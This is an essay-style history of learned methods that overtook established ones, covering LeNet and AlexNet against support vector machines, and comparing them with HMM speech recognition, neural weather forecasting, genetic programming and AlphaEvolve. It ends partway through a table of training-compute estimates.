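A convolutional network slides its kernel (the small grid of shared weights) over an image's pixels, as the Go network did over stones. The weighted sums of the pixels at each position form a feature map, which shows where in the image a pattern occurs. Suppose white pixels are 0, black pixels are 1, and a three-by-three kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 3 where white on the left meets black on the right and 0 on a plain area, so the feature map marks the left edges of pen strokes.

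LeNet-5, the best-known of the Bell Labs networks, shows how much this saves. Its input is an image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers. Its first layer has six feature maps of 28 by 28 units, 4,704 units in all, and each unit looks at a patch of five by five pixels. The layer could have had three designs:

| First layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connected to every pixel | 4,704 × (1,024 + 1) | 4,821,600 |
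| Every unit connected to its own patch, with its own weights | 4,704 × (25 + 1) | 122,304 |
| Every unit connected to its own patch, with one set of weights per map | 6 × (25 + 1) | 156 |

The added 1 is the bias. Local connections reduce both the arithmetic and the number of parameters, while sharing weights reduces only the parameters, because the network still applies the same 26 numbers at all 784 positions in each map. Convolution therefore reduces the number of examples a network needs more than it reduces the computation.

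After a convolutional layer, LeNet-5 averages each block of two by two units, which halves the width and height of the map. The exact position of a stroke then matters less, and the next convolutional layer can combine strokes into larger shapes.

### The digit readers of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues described the first of these networks to learn its kernels from real mail. The digits came from zip codes on envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The team shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels, trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on another 2,007. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 parameters. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0 per cent of the test digits.

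Within months, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described a second network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They removed about three quarters of the parameters from an earlier design, leaving 2,578. The error rate was 3.4 per cent on a test set that included 700 printed digits as well as handwritten ones. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6 per cent. About half of the errors came from digits that an earlier program had cut out badly, and another quarter from wrong labels. Two people who later read the same test digits had an average error rate of 2.5 per cent, so the network was already within a few points of human accuracy.

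A mail sorter or a bank can send doubtful cases to a clerk, so the team also measured what share of digits the network had to reject to keep its errors down to 1 per cent. It had to reject 9 per cent of handwritten digits, a slightly optimistic figure because the team chose the rejection thresholds on the test set. The trained network ran on a signal-processing chip in a personal computer at ten to twelve digits a second, including image capture.

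Le Cun and colleagues had picked digits partly because the task was simple for machine vision. The images were black and white, the digits were usually easy to separate from the background, and there were only ten categories. Photographs of everyday objects have none of these advantages.

### LeNet-5 and the cheque readers

Over the next nine years the group enlarged its networks as it obtained more data. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. They had assembled it by mixing two US government collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and a much messier one by high-school students. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters and 345,000 connections. The team compared it with many other methods on the same test digits:

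| Method | Error on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0 |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7 |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers, with distorted training images | 2.45 |
| Support vector machine, ordinary version | 1.4 (1.1 in another group's test) |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95 |
| LeNet-5, with distorted training images | 0.8 |
| Support vector machine, best version | 0.8 |
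| Three smaller LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted training images | 0.7 |

A program made the distorted images by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing or slanting copies of the training digits. Convolution clearly mattered, because when both trained with distorted images, the best fully connected network made about three times as many errors as LeNet-5. A fully connected network did better when a program first straightened the slanting digits, but its error rate of 1.6 per cent was still well above the 0.95 per cent that LeNet-5 achieved without straightening. But LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these rates at about 0.1 of a percentage point, so the convolutional networks' lead over the best support vector machine is too small to be meaningful.

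The networks were stronger commercially. From 1996, banks used NCR machines that read the amounts on cheques with LeNet-5. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues gave the volume as several million cheques a day in their paper's abstract but as millions a month in its introduction. A later estimate for 2001 was 20 million a day, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States. LeNet-5 was one part of the system. Other modules, some designed by hand, found the amount on the cheque, cut it into possible characters and chose the most plausible reading.

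So by 2000 a learned method had held a real market for several years. It then spread very little for more than a decade.

### Support vector machines

One obstacle, the support vector machine (SVM), came from the same department. Isabelle Guyon worked there in Larry Jackel's group, alongside LeCun and the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) dates the modern SVM to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser, who had helped to build the digit networks of 1989, decided to implement an algorithm of Vapnik's. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995), which Jackel, Vapnik and LeCun wrote with others, compared SVMs with convolutional networks on digits.

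To separate two classes, such as threes and eights, an SVM compares a new image *x* with stored training images *x*ᵢ:

f(*x*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x* · *x*ᵢ)^*d* + *b*

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes, *x* · *x*ᵢ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds the products, and the sign of the total gives the answer. Raising the product to the power *d* lets the classifier take account of combinations of pixels. For images with only two pixels and *d* = 2,

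(*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)² = *x*₁²*z*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *x*₂²*z*₂²

The left side takes one more multiplication than an ordinary comparison, but it compares every product of two pixels in one image with the same product in the other. With *d* = 4, it compares products of four pixels. A 784-pixel MNIST image has about 16 billion of these, and the program never has to list them. Training chooses the weights *α*ᵢ that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Most of the weights are zero, and the images with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

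Training a support vector machine (SVM) is a problem with a single best solution, while a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on many choices that require experience. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture from his online course, Geoffrey Hinton said that SVMs took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. By the late 1990s, he said, most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation.

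The ordinary SVM also had no built-in knowledge of images, yet its accuracy was within half a percentage point of LeNet-5's. A researcher looking only at accuracy could reasonably conclude that years of work on network design had gained very little. But the SVM needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, about forty times as many as LeNet-5. It also learns only one layer of weights, on top of features fixed in advance, so it cannot build complicated features out of simple ones. This limitation matters little for centred digits, because examples of the same digit have similar pixels. It matters a great deal for photographs, where two pictures of dogs may have almost no matching pixels.

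Some statisticians had doubted the networks from the start. Breiman (1995) called networks trained by backpropagation the "current panacea" of machine learning. His example was a set of images of healthy and diseased bones. A neural network at the Mayo Clinic classified them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a quick attempt with decision trees got 96 per cent. He thought any reasonable method would have done about as well. He was probably right about small, easy data sets, and most data sets in 1995 were small.

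### Photographs before 2012

LeCun and colleagues described the standard recognition system of 1998 as two modules. A feature extractor, mostly designed by hand, reduced the image to a short list of measurements, and a general-purpose learned classifier used the list to assign the image to a category. They argued that accuracy depended largely on the designer's choice of features and that designers had to start again for each new problem.

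For photographs, this arrangement lasted until 2012, though the features improved. The most widely used, SIFT, was introduced in 1999. It divides an image patch into a four-by-four grid of cells and measures the strength of the edges in each cell in eight directions, producing 128 numbers. A typical recognition program computed these numbers for hundreds of patches, grouped similar patches into a vocabulary of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred, and passed the counts to an SVM. The counts change little when an object moves within the picture, so the designers had built in by hand much of what convolution and averaging provide.

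Hand-designed features also suited a field with few labelled photographs. Caltech-101, a standard test from 2003, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and researchers often trained on 30 or fewer per category. MNIST had 6,000 images per digit. LeCun and colleagues had credited the progress of learned methods partly to large databases, which they said existed for problems with a large market, such as handwriting. Nobody had a comparable commercial reason to label a million photographs of everyday things.

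Convolutional networks also recognised objects well where labelled pictures were plentiful. In 2005 LeNet-7, with about 91,000 parameters, beat SVMs on NORB, a large collection of studio photographs of toys. But NORB covered only a few dozen toys under controlled lighting, and the result persuaded few people who worked on ordinary photographs.

### The wager of 1995

According to Hinton's lecture, Jackel and Vapnik made two bets in 1995, at the height of the competition between their two sides. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would win anyway if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

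Both lost their bets. No such theory existed in 2000, and in 2005 people were still training networks by backpropagation, including the one that beat SVMs on the toys. Vapnik's bet failed as worded, but he was closer to right about the mood of the field, since few researchers outside LeCun's circle would have chosen a convolutional network that year.

The two men agreed that the networks worked but disagreed about whether a theory would come to justify them. Vapnik expected methods without a theory to give way to methods with one. How the networks would do with a thousand times more parameters turned out to matter more, and neither bet addressed that. Hinton also pointed to scale in 2012, saying that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that Vapnik remained sceptical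 at a meeting that year, where he acknowledged the impressive results of deep networks but said that the networks had the flavour of brute force.

### AlexNet

ImageNet removed the shortage of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues collected millions of pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. From 2010 they ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Since a photograph often shows several things, a program could name five categories for each one, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent.

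In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had extra training on other ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave an error rate of 16.4 per cent, still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's.

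The 2012 ImageNet result meets every condition for a crossover. An outside group had set the test, the incumbents had had two years to adapt to it, and the gap was far too large to be noise. The lead also lasted, with convolutional networks dominating the contest from the following year. Networks had won narrower image contests earlier, including one for reading German traffic signs in 2011, but the crossover for general photographs came in 2012.

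AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with about 60 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. Running one photograph through the network takes about 700 million multiplications, and the team went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. By a rough count, training AlexNet took nearly 200,000 times as much arithmetic as training LeNet-5. LeNet-5 had trained for two to three days on one processor of the late 1990s, which would have needed more than a thousand years to train AlexNet.

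LeCun told chip designers in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware", and these figures support him. But the Toronto team had also changed the training. Their units used the response max(0, *x*) instead of an S-shaped curve, which made the network learn several times faster. To limit memorization, they trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs and randomly switched off half the units in two of the fully connected layers, a method called dropout. Since the data, hardware and methods all changed together, we cannot tell from AlexNet's result how much each contributed.

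### Old methods on new hardware

Two years before AlexNet, a group in Lugano, Switzerland, kept the old methods and mainly changed the hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained fully connected networks on MNIST by ordinary backpropagation, without convolution or pre-training. A graphics card made training about 40 times faster than it was on a standard processor.

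| Hidden layers | Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Error on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record, held by a convolutional network with pre-training, was 39. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, so it is fair to say that the plain network matched the most elaborate methods. Even that was surprising, because researchers still thought that deep fully connected networks needed pre-training. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that ordinary backpropagation only needed more time, and their results support this. The group soon combined several such networks into committees, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports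 that these beat every earlier published method.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their best network would have taken about half a year to train on a standard 2010 processor, and about ten years on one from the 1990s, which was at least 20 times slower.

Much of the improvement since 1998 came before graphics cards, through a better way of making training images. In the experiment, a program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training digits before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping, which imitates the tremor of the hand, dates from 2003. That year, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units reached an error rate of 0.70 per cent. The best fully connected network of 1998 had reached 1.6 per cent, even with straightened digits.

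The computing needed was also closer to what was available in the 1990s than the figures for ordinary processors suggest. Training the smallest network took at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ weight updates, based on the stated top speed of five billion a second. In 1998 the Berkeley speech group's special processors made 10¹⁵ updates in three weeks. Judging by the number of updates alone, they could have trained the smallest network in about nine days, and it made fewer errors than anything LeCun and colleagues reported that year. So for digits, at least, the main obstacle for a well-equipped laboratory in 1998 was probably the lack of a reason to try, rather than a lack of computing power.

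### New methods on the old network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network, with its 9,760 parameters, then added modern training methods one at a time. The original digits were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of training and test examples as the original. Training had taken three days in 1989 and now took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, or 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the original, probably in part because the digits were not the same.

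| Version | Training digits | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also dropout and the max(0, *x*) response | 7,291 | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

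Modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors without extra data or a larger network. More data alone removed about a third, and the two together removed about 70 per cent. With so few errors, the smaller improvements could be due to chance. Karpathy also chose his changes while watching the test results, which makes the later rows look slightly better than they should.

The largest single gain came from shifting the images by a pixel. LeCun's group was doing this by 1998, and it requires no mathematics that was missing in 1989. The 1989 network could therefore have performed considerably better, and some of that improvement required only that somebody try the right thing. But while Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, each attempt in 1989 took three days, and would have taken almost twelve with the full set of modern methods. After these changes he ran out of easy improvements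 and expected further gains to need a larger network, for which the 1989 workstation would have been too slow.

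## Comparison cases: hidden Markov models, weather forecasting and genetic programming

Each false start has a plausible explanation, such as slow computers, scarce data or an unrealistic test. These explanations need checking against methods that succeeded sooner, because a handicap those methods shared cannot explain a delay by itself. For example, hidden Markov models took over speech recognition in the 1980s on slower computers than 1990s neural networks had.

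The table records the same items for two methods that won and for one that has not won in its original form.

| | Hidden Markov models | Neural weather forecasts | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong result | 1975 to 1976 | 2018 to 2020 | 1994 to 1996 |
| Crossover | Mid to late 1980s | 2022 to 2023 | None |
| Realism of the test | Spoken sentences, on narrow tasks | Real weather over the whole globe | Separate problems that the researchers chose |
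| Margin to the best incumbent | Unknown until the shared tests of the mid-1980s | Over twice the incumbent's error in 2020, about a tenth less in 2022 | Seldom measured |
| Data available | A few speakers at first, over a hundred by 1988 | About forty years of global records | None needed, but each candidate needs automatic scoring |
| Response to scale | More speech supported more detailed models | Errors fell quickly with larger networks and better designs | Harder problems solved with each tenfold rise in computing |

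### Statistical speech recognition, 1971 to 1988

In 1971 the US defence research agency, then called ARPA, started a five-year project on speech understanding. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* lists Carnegie Mellon University and the companies BBN and SDC as the first contractors. ARPA wanted a system that handled connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstood fewer than one sentence in ten.

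Most of the teams tried to write down what experts know about speech. In Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, separate modules contained rules about sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and exchanged hypotheses through a shared store called the blackboard. One module might use sounds to suggest a word, while another used grammar to predict which words could follow it. A scheduler chose which hypothesis to pursue next.

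James Baker, a graduate student at the same university, put all the knowledge in his 1975 Dragon system into a single HMM. The program looked for the most probable path through it, as the recognizers of the 1990s did. *The Harpy speech recognition system* describes how Harpy, a third Carnegie Mellon system, grew out of a comparison between Dragon and Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II. Harpy stored its knowledge as a network of states, as Dragon did, but without Dragon's transition probabilities. To save time, it followed only a few of the best paths at once.

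Harpy met ARPA's targets in 1976. On a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, it misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences from male and female speakers. Hearsay-II was about as accurate but 2 to 20 times slower. BBN's HWIM answered questions about travel budgets and understood about half of its test sentences. Its grammar allowed many more sentences than the other systems' did, so these figures don't rank the three exactly. Still, Harpy was the project's most successful system, and it had taken its network from the statistical challenger, although people had written the knowledge inside it.

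The other main statistical effort was at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek led a group from 1972, outside ARPA's project. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, the group treated recognition as a statistical decoding problem and estimated the probabilities from data, as later recognizers did. By 1987 IBM had a dictation system with a 20,000-word vocabulary, for speakers who paused after each word.

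For about a decade, no common test compared IBM's approach with the rule-based one. Then, according to KubeDojo, the programme manager Charles Wayne restarted US government funding in the mid-1980s and organized it around shared evaluations. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon completed Sphinx, an HMM recognizer that worked for speakers it had not trained on. With a vocabulary of 997 words, it recognized 96 per cent of words when a grammar narrowed the choice to about 20 at each point, and 71 per cent without a grammar.

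Carnegie Mellon, BBN and SRI had all worked on rule-based systems in the 1970s, and by about 1990 all three had built HMM recognizers. Their adoption of HMMs is as strong evidence of the method's success as the scores. In 1990, Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* described the progression from heuristic algorithms to detailed statistical methods as having already happened.

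Thirteen years passed between Dragon and Sphinx, almost as long as the shortest estimate of the gap for images, and by a strict reading of the definition Dragon was a false start. The crossover may have come several years before Sphinx, but nobody can date it without a shared test. The clearer difference from the neural recognizers is that HMMs gained ground through most of the period and led within a few years once shared tests began. SPRACH and its predecessors spent most of a decade in such tests and fell further behind.

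HMMs also benefited from more recorded speech. In 1985 Robert Mercer of IBM told a workshop that "there is no data like more data". An HMM's training procedure can refine thousands of probabilities from new recordings without human work, whereas experts have to revise rules one at a time. Sphinx was trained on 4,200 sentences from 105 speakers, far too many for a team to study by hand. Some phoneticians thought their knowledge was sound and recognizers lacked only a unifying framework for using it. The HMM turned out to provide one for part of that knowledge, since people still wrote the pronouncing dictionaries and chose the phones.

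Winning in the laboratory did not make speech recognition widely useful. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, published after Apple introduced Siri, opens by asking why the technology took so long to reach that level.

### Neural weather forecasting, 2018 to 2026

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each box change over the next few minutes. Repeating this calculation well over a thousand times gives a ten-day forecast. The leading model is usually the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the weather offices of many countries.

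A neural weather model replaces the equations with a network. The network takes the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid and outputs their values some hours later, commonly six. The program then uses that output as the network's next input. With six-hour steps, a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, and an error in an early step affects all the later ones.

Training a learned weather model requires a long and complete record of the weather, which ECMWF had in its ERA5 reanalysis. ERA5 reconstructs the hourly state of the whole atmosphere over several decades by combining old observations with short forecasts from a single version of the IFS, dating from 2016. The learned models were therefore trained on data produced partly by the system they competed with. Developers have mostly used the years since 1979. Forty years contain about 350,000 hourly states, though consecutive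 hours are nearly identical.

The first global networks used coarse grids. In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF trained one on a grid with points six degrees apart, or more than 600 kilometres at the equator. In 2020 Stephan Rasp and colleagues published WeatherBench, a shared test for such networks. That year Jonathan Weyn, Dale Durran and Rich Caruana used a finer grid and improved on WeatherBench's simplest network. Rasp and Nils Thuerey improved on those results in 2021 with a deep residual network. FourCastNet, which the chip company Nvidia helped to develop, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed.

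The usual test measures errors in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height, roughly five and a half kilometres, shows the position of the large weather systems. The table converts the published errors to metres:

| Forecast | Grid spacing (km) | Typical error after five days (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network, 2020 | About 600 | 77 |
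| Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2020 | About 200 | 62 |
| Rasp and Thuerey, 2021 | About 600 | 51 |
| FourCastNet, 2022 | About 28 | 47 |
| Pangu-Weather, 2022 | About 28 | 30 |
| ECMWF's physical model | About 9 | 34 |

The top rows gave good reason to doubt that networks would catch up soon. In early 2021, Martin Schultz and colleagues asked in a review whether deep learning could beat numerical weather prediction. They did not rule it out, but thought it would take several fundamental breakthroughs. Pangu-Weather, a deep learning model, appeared less than two years later.

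A finer grid explains surprisingly little of the improvement. FourCastNet had about 500 times as many grid points as Rasp and Thuerey's network, but its error was only 4 metres lower. Pangu-Weather used the same grid and reanalysis as FourCastNet, and its error was more than a third lower. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) describes a model that treats height as a third dimension instead of stacking the layers of the atmosphere as separate images. The model also included a separate network trained for 24-hour steps, so a five-day forecast needed 5 steps instead of 20. Pangu-Weather also used a great deal of computing, so the scores alone do not separate the effect of design from that of scale.

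DeepMind's GraphCast followed within weeks as a preprint and appeared in *Science* in 2023. It passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the IFS on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. Lang and Magnusson (2025), of ECMWF, write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and similar systems match or exceed physical models in single forecasts.

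These tests were realistic in most respects, since they used the measures by which forecasters already judged physical models. But many early tests favoured the networks by starting each forecast from ERA5, which is more accurate than the analyses most weather offices have when they must issue a forecast, and becomes available only after a delay. *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023) removed this advantage by starting Pangu-Weather and three national physical models from the same operational analyses. Pangu-Weather clearly improved on the US model and one Chinese model, while the comparison with a second Chinese model, GRAPES, was mixed. Pangu-Weather's forecasts did get worse without ERA5, but not enough to lose the overall comparison.

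ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its own network, the AIFS, on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the AIFS outperforms the best physical models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF still runs its physical model alongside the AIFS. On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version of the AIFS, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

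The early networks date from 2018 and the crossover on the main scores from 2022 or 2023, so the gap was about five years. It would be longer if counted from the 1990s, when meteorologists began using small networks to correct the output of physical models, but those networks did not forecast the global weather themselves.

### What the weather networks still do worse

One weakness of the learned forecasts is their lack of fine detail. According to ECMWF, the learned ensemble has a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical one. The usual training method, which minimizes the squared error, makes the problem worse. If the pressure at a certain place is equally likely to be 10 units above normal or 10 below, a network trained this way will predict normal pressure, even though that cannot happen. Over several days, such averaging blurs storms and weakens the extremes.

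ECMWF reduced the blurring in its ensemble by training on a different loss, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is the actual value, *X* and *X*′ are two forecasts drawn from the ensemble, and E denotes an average. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the actual value, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other. In the example, an ensemble whose members all predict normal pressure scores 10. An ensemble with half its members at +10 and half at −10 has an average error of 10 and an average difference between members of 10, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Training therefore now favours the two realistic outcomes over the blurred one.

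Networks can also produce physically impossible values, such as a small negative amount of rain, because ordinary training does not rule them out. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes added output layers that keep quantities like rainfall within their physical limits, and reports that these constraints substantially improved precipitation forecasts.

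Errors on unusual events are harder to fix because the record contains few examples. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), a study from a Chinese weather observatory, found that physical models did better than Pangu-Weather on typhoons that abruptly changed direction. Pangu-Weather was more than two years old by then, so newer networks may do better, but good average scores for cyclone tracks do not guarantee good forecasts of the most dangerous turns. In 2026 ECMWF's newsletter reported a generally favourable verdict: learned forecasts are more skilful for many parameters and change less from one run to the next.

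The networks also still depend on the established physical models. Each AIFS forecast starts from an analysis that ECMWF makes by fitting its physical model to the latest observations.

### Genetic programming and Koza's forecast

Genetic programming starts with a population of random computer programs, runs each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then builds the next generation by copying high-scoring programs, swapping parts between them and making random changes. John Koza of Stanford University did more than anyone to develop the method, and in a 1992 book he argued that almost any problem in artificial intelligence could be recast as a search for a program.

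Much of his best-known work was on electrical circuits. Each evolved program builds a circuit by adding and connecting components, and a simulator calculates how well the circuit works. One search produced a ladder of capacitors and inductors that filters out unwanted frequencies and would have infringed a patent George Campbell obtained in 1917.

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, lists 76 results from many research groups. He linked the 28 from his own group up to 2002 to the computers that had produced them:

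| Computer in use | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 1994 to 1997 | 9 | 2 | Problems unrelated to patents |
| 1995 to 2000 | 204 | 12 | Twentieth-century patented inventions |
| 1999 to 2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits including their physical layout |
| 2000 to 2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Twenty-first-century patented inventions |

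Runs of about a month on the last machine, nearly ten times longer than usual, also led to two new inventions that received a US patent. Koza concluded that genetic programming could take advantage of exponentially growing computing power. He calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every 18 months, an 80-hour job would take 48 minutes a decade later, and he expected "an increasing flow" of more impressive results.

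The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A result counts as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention or performing competitively in a contest. Koza's list includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. Few of the criteria require beating the best current method, so even a long list of such results need not contain a crossover. The researchers also chose the problems, and the list leaves out their failures, so it gives no success rate.

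Genetic programming's results improved with computing power, but the improvement required large increases in it. The last machine was 68 times as fast as the one used from 1995 to 2000 and produced the same number of results, though in less than half the time and on more recent inventions. Koza explained that large designs are difficult because, as the number of working parts grows, the chance that a random program contains a reasonably good combination becomes vanishingly small. If each part has one chance in ten of being right, four parts together have one chance in 10,000 and eight have one in 100 million. Selection helps by rewarding partly correct designs, but where it gives no such guidance, each extra part in this example requires ten times as much computing.

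Computing power kept growing after 2010, but genetic programming did not spread as Koza had hoped. It found lasting uses in scheduling and in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits data. No large branch of engineering appears to have made it the standard design method, and it did not replace human programmers.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines evolutionary search with large language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

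1. Take a program from a database of earlier attempts, together with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the code.
4. Run the changed program and score it automatically.
5. Store the program and its score in the database.

The main difference from Koza's method is in the third step. Classical genetic programming needs handwritten rules for changing programs, and most of the changes are useless. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can propose a change that a programmer might make, such as a better optimization method. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller language models, needed millions.

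AlphaEvolve's results also meet a stricter standard than Koza's criteria. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, which came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. At Google, a scheduling formula it discovered recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, and a faster routine shortened the training of the Gemini language models by 1 per cent. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

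Researchers dispute how much of this success comes from evolution. In its developers' tests on two problems, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when the language model always started from the same initial program. It also did worse when it used only a small language model.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an open-source evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first simpler method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring the better ones, and equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

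On one of these problems, the formulation mattered much more than the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. But the simple methods fell well short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, while the simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert guidance.

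Long chains of improvement appear to be rare in individual runs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of search, from four such systems. The best program was typically only six generations from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. The most common type of change was adjusting numerical settings. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

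AlphaEvolve is therefore a late success for the general idea of keeping a population of programs and selecting among them with automatic tests, but only a weak one for genetic programming as Koza practised it. He expected faster computers to make random variation and selection productive enough. Instead, language models replaced the random variation, and most of the computing power went into training them by backpropagation. AlphaEvolve was therefore not a proper test of his forecast, which would require running his original method on the computers of 2025.

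## What separated the false starts from the crossovers

Growth in computing power does not by itself decide which methods win. By 2002 Koza's group had a computer 13,900 times as fast as its first, yet genetic programming had not displaced any established method. TD-Gammon, by contrast, took the lead in backgammon after about a month's training on one workstation.

### The cases side by side

Training compute can be estimated as about six operations per weight for each example the network processed. The network performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, and backpropagation takes about four more operations.

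Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on machine-learning models, lists 1.8 × 10¹³ training operations for TD-Gammon and 1.5 × 10¹² for the 1989 zip-code network. A direct count for TD-Gammon gives nearly the same total, 1.9 × 10¹³. The program had 25,000 weights and trained on 300,000 games of about 55 positions each. At each position it scored about 20 moves, using two operations per weight for each move, and then made one update, using six operations per weight. The zip-code figure would imply about 530 passes through the 7,291 training digits, so it was probably estimated from the three days of machine time and may be much too high.

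The other estimates follow from figures given for each case:

| Network | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Berkeley, 1998 | 10¹⁵ weight updates × 6 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
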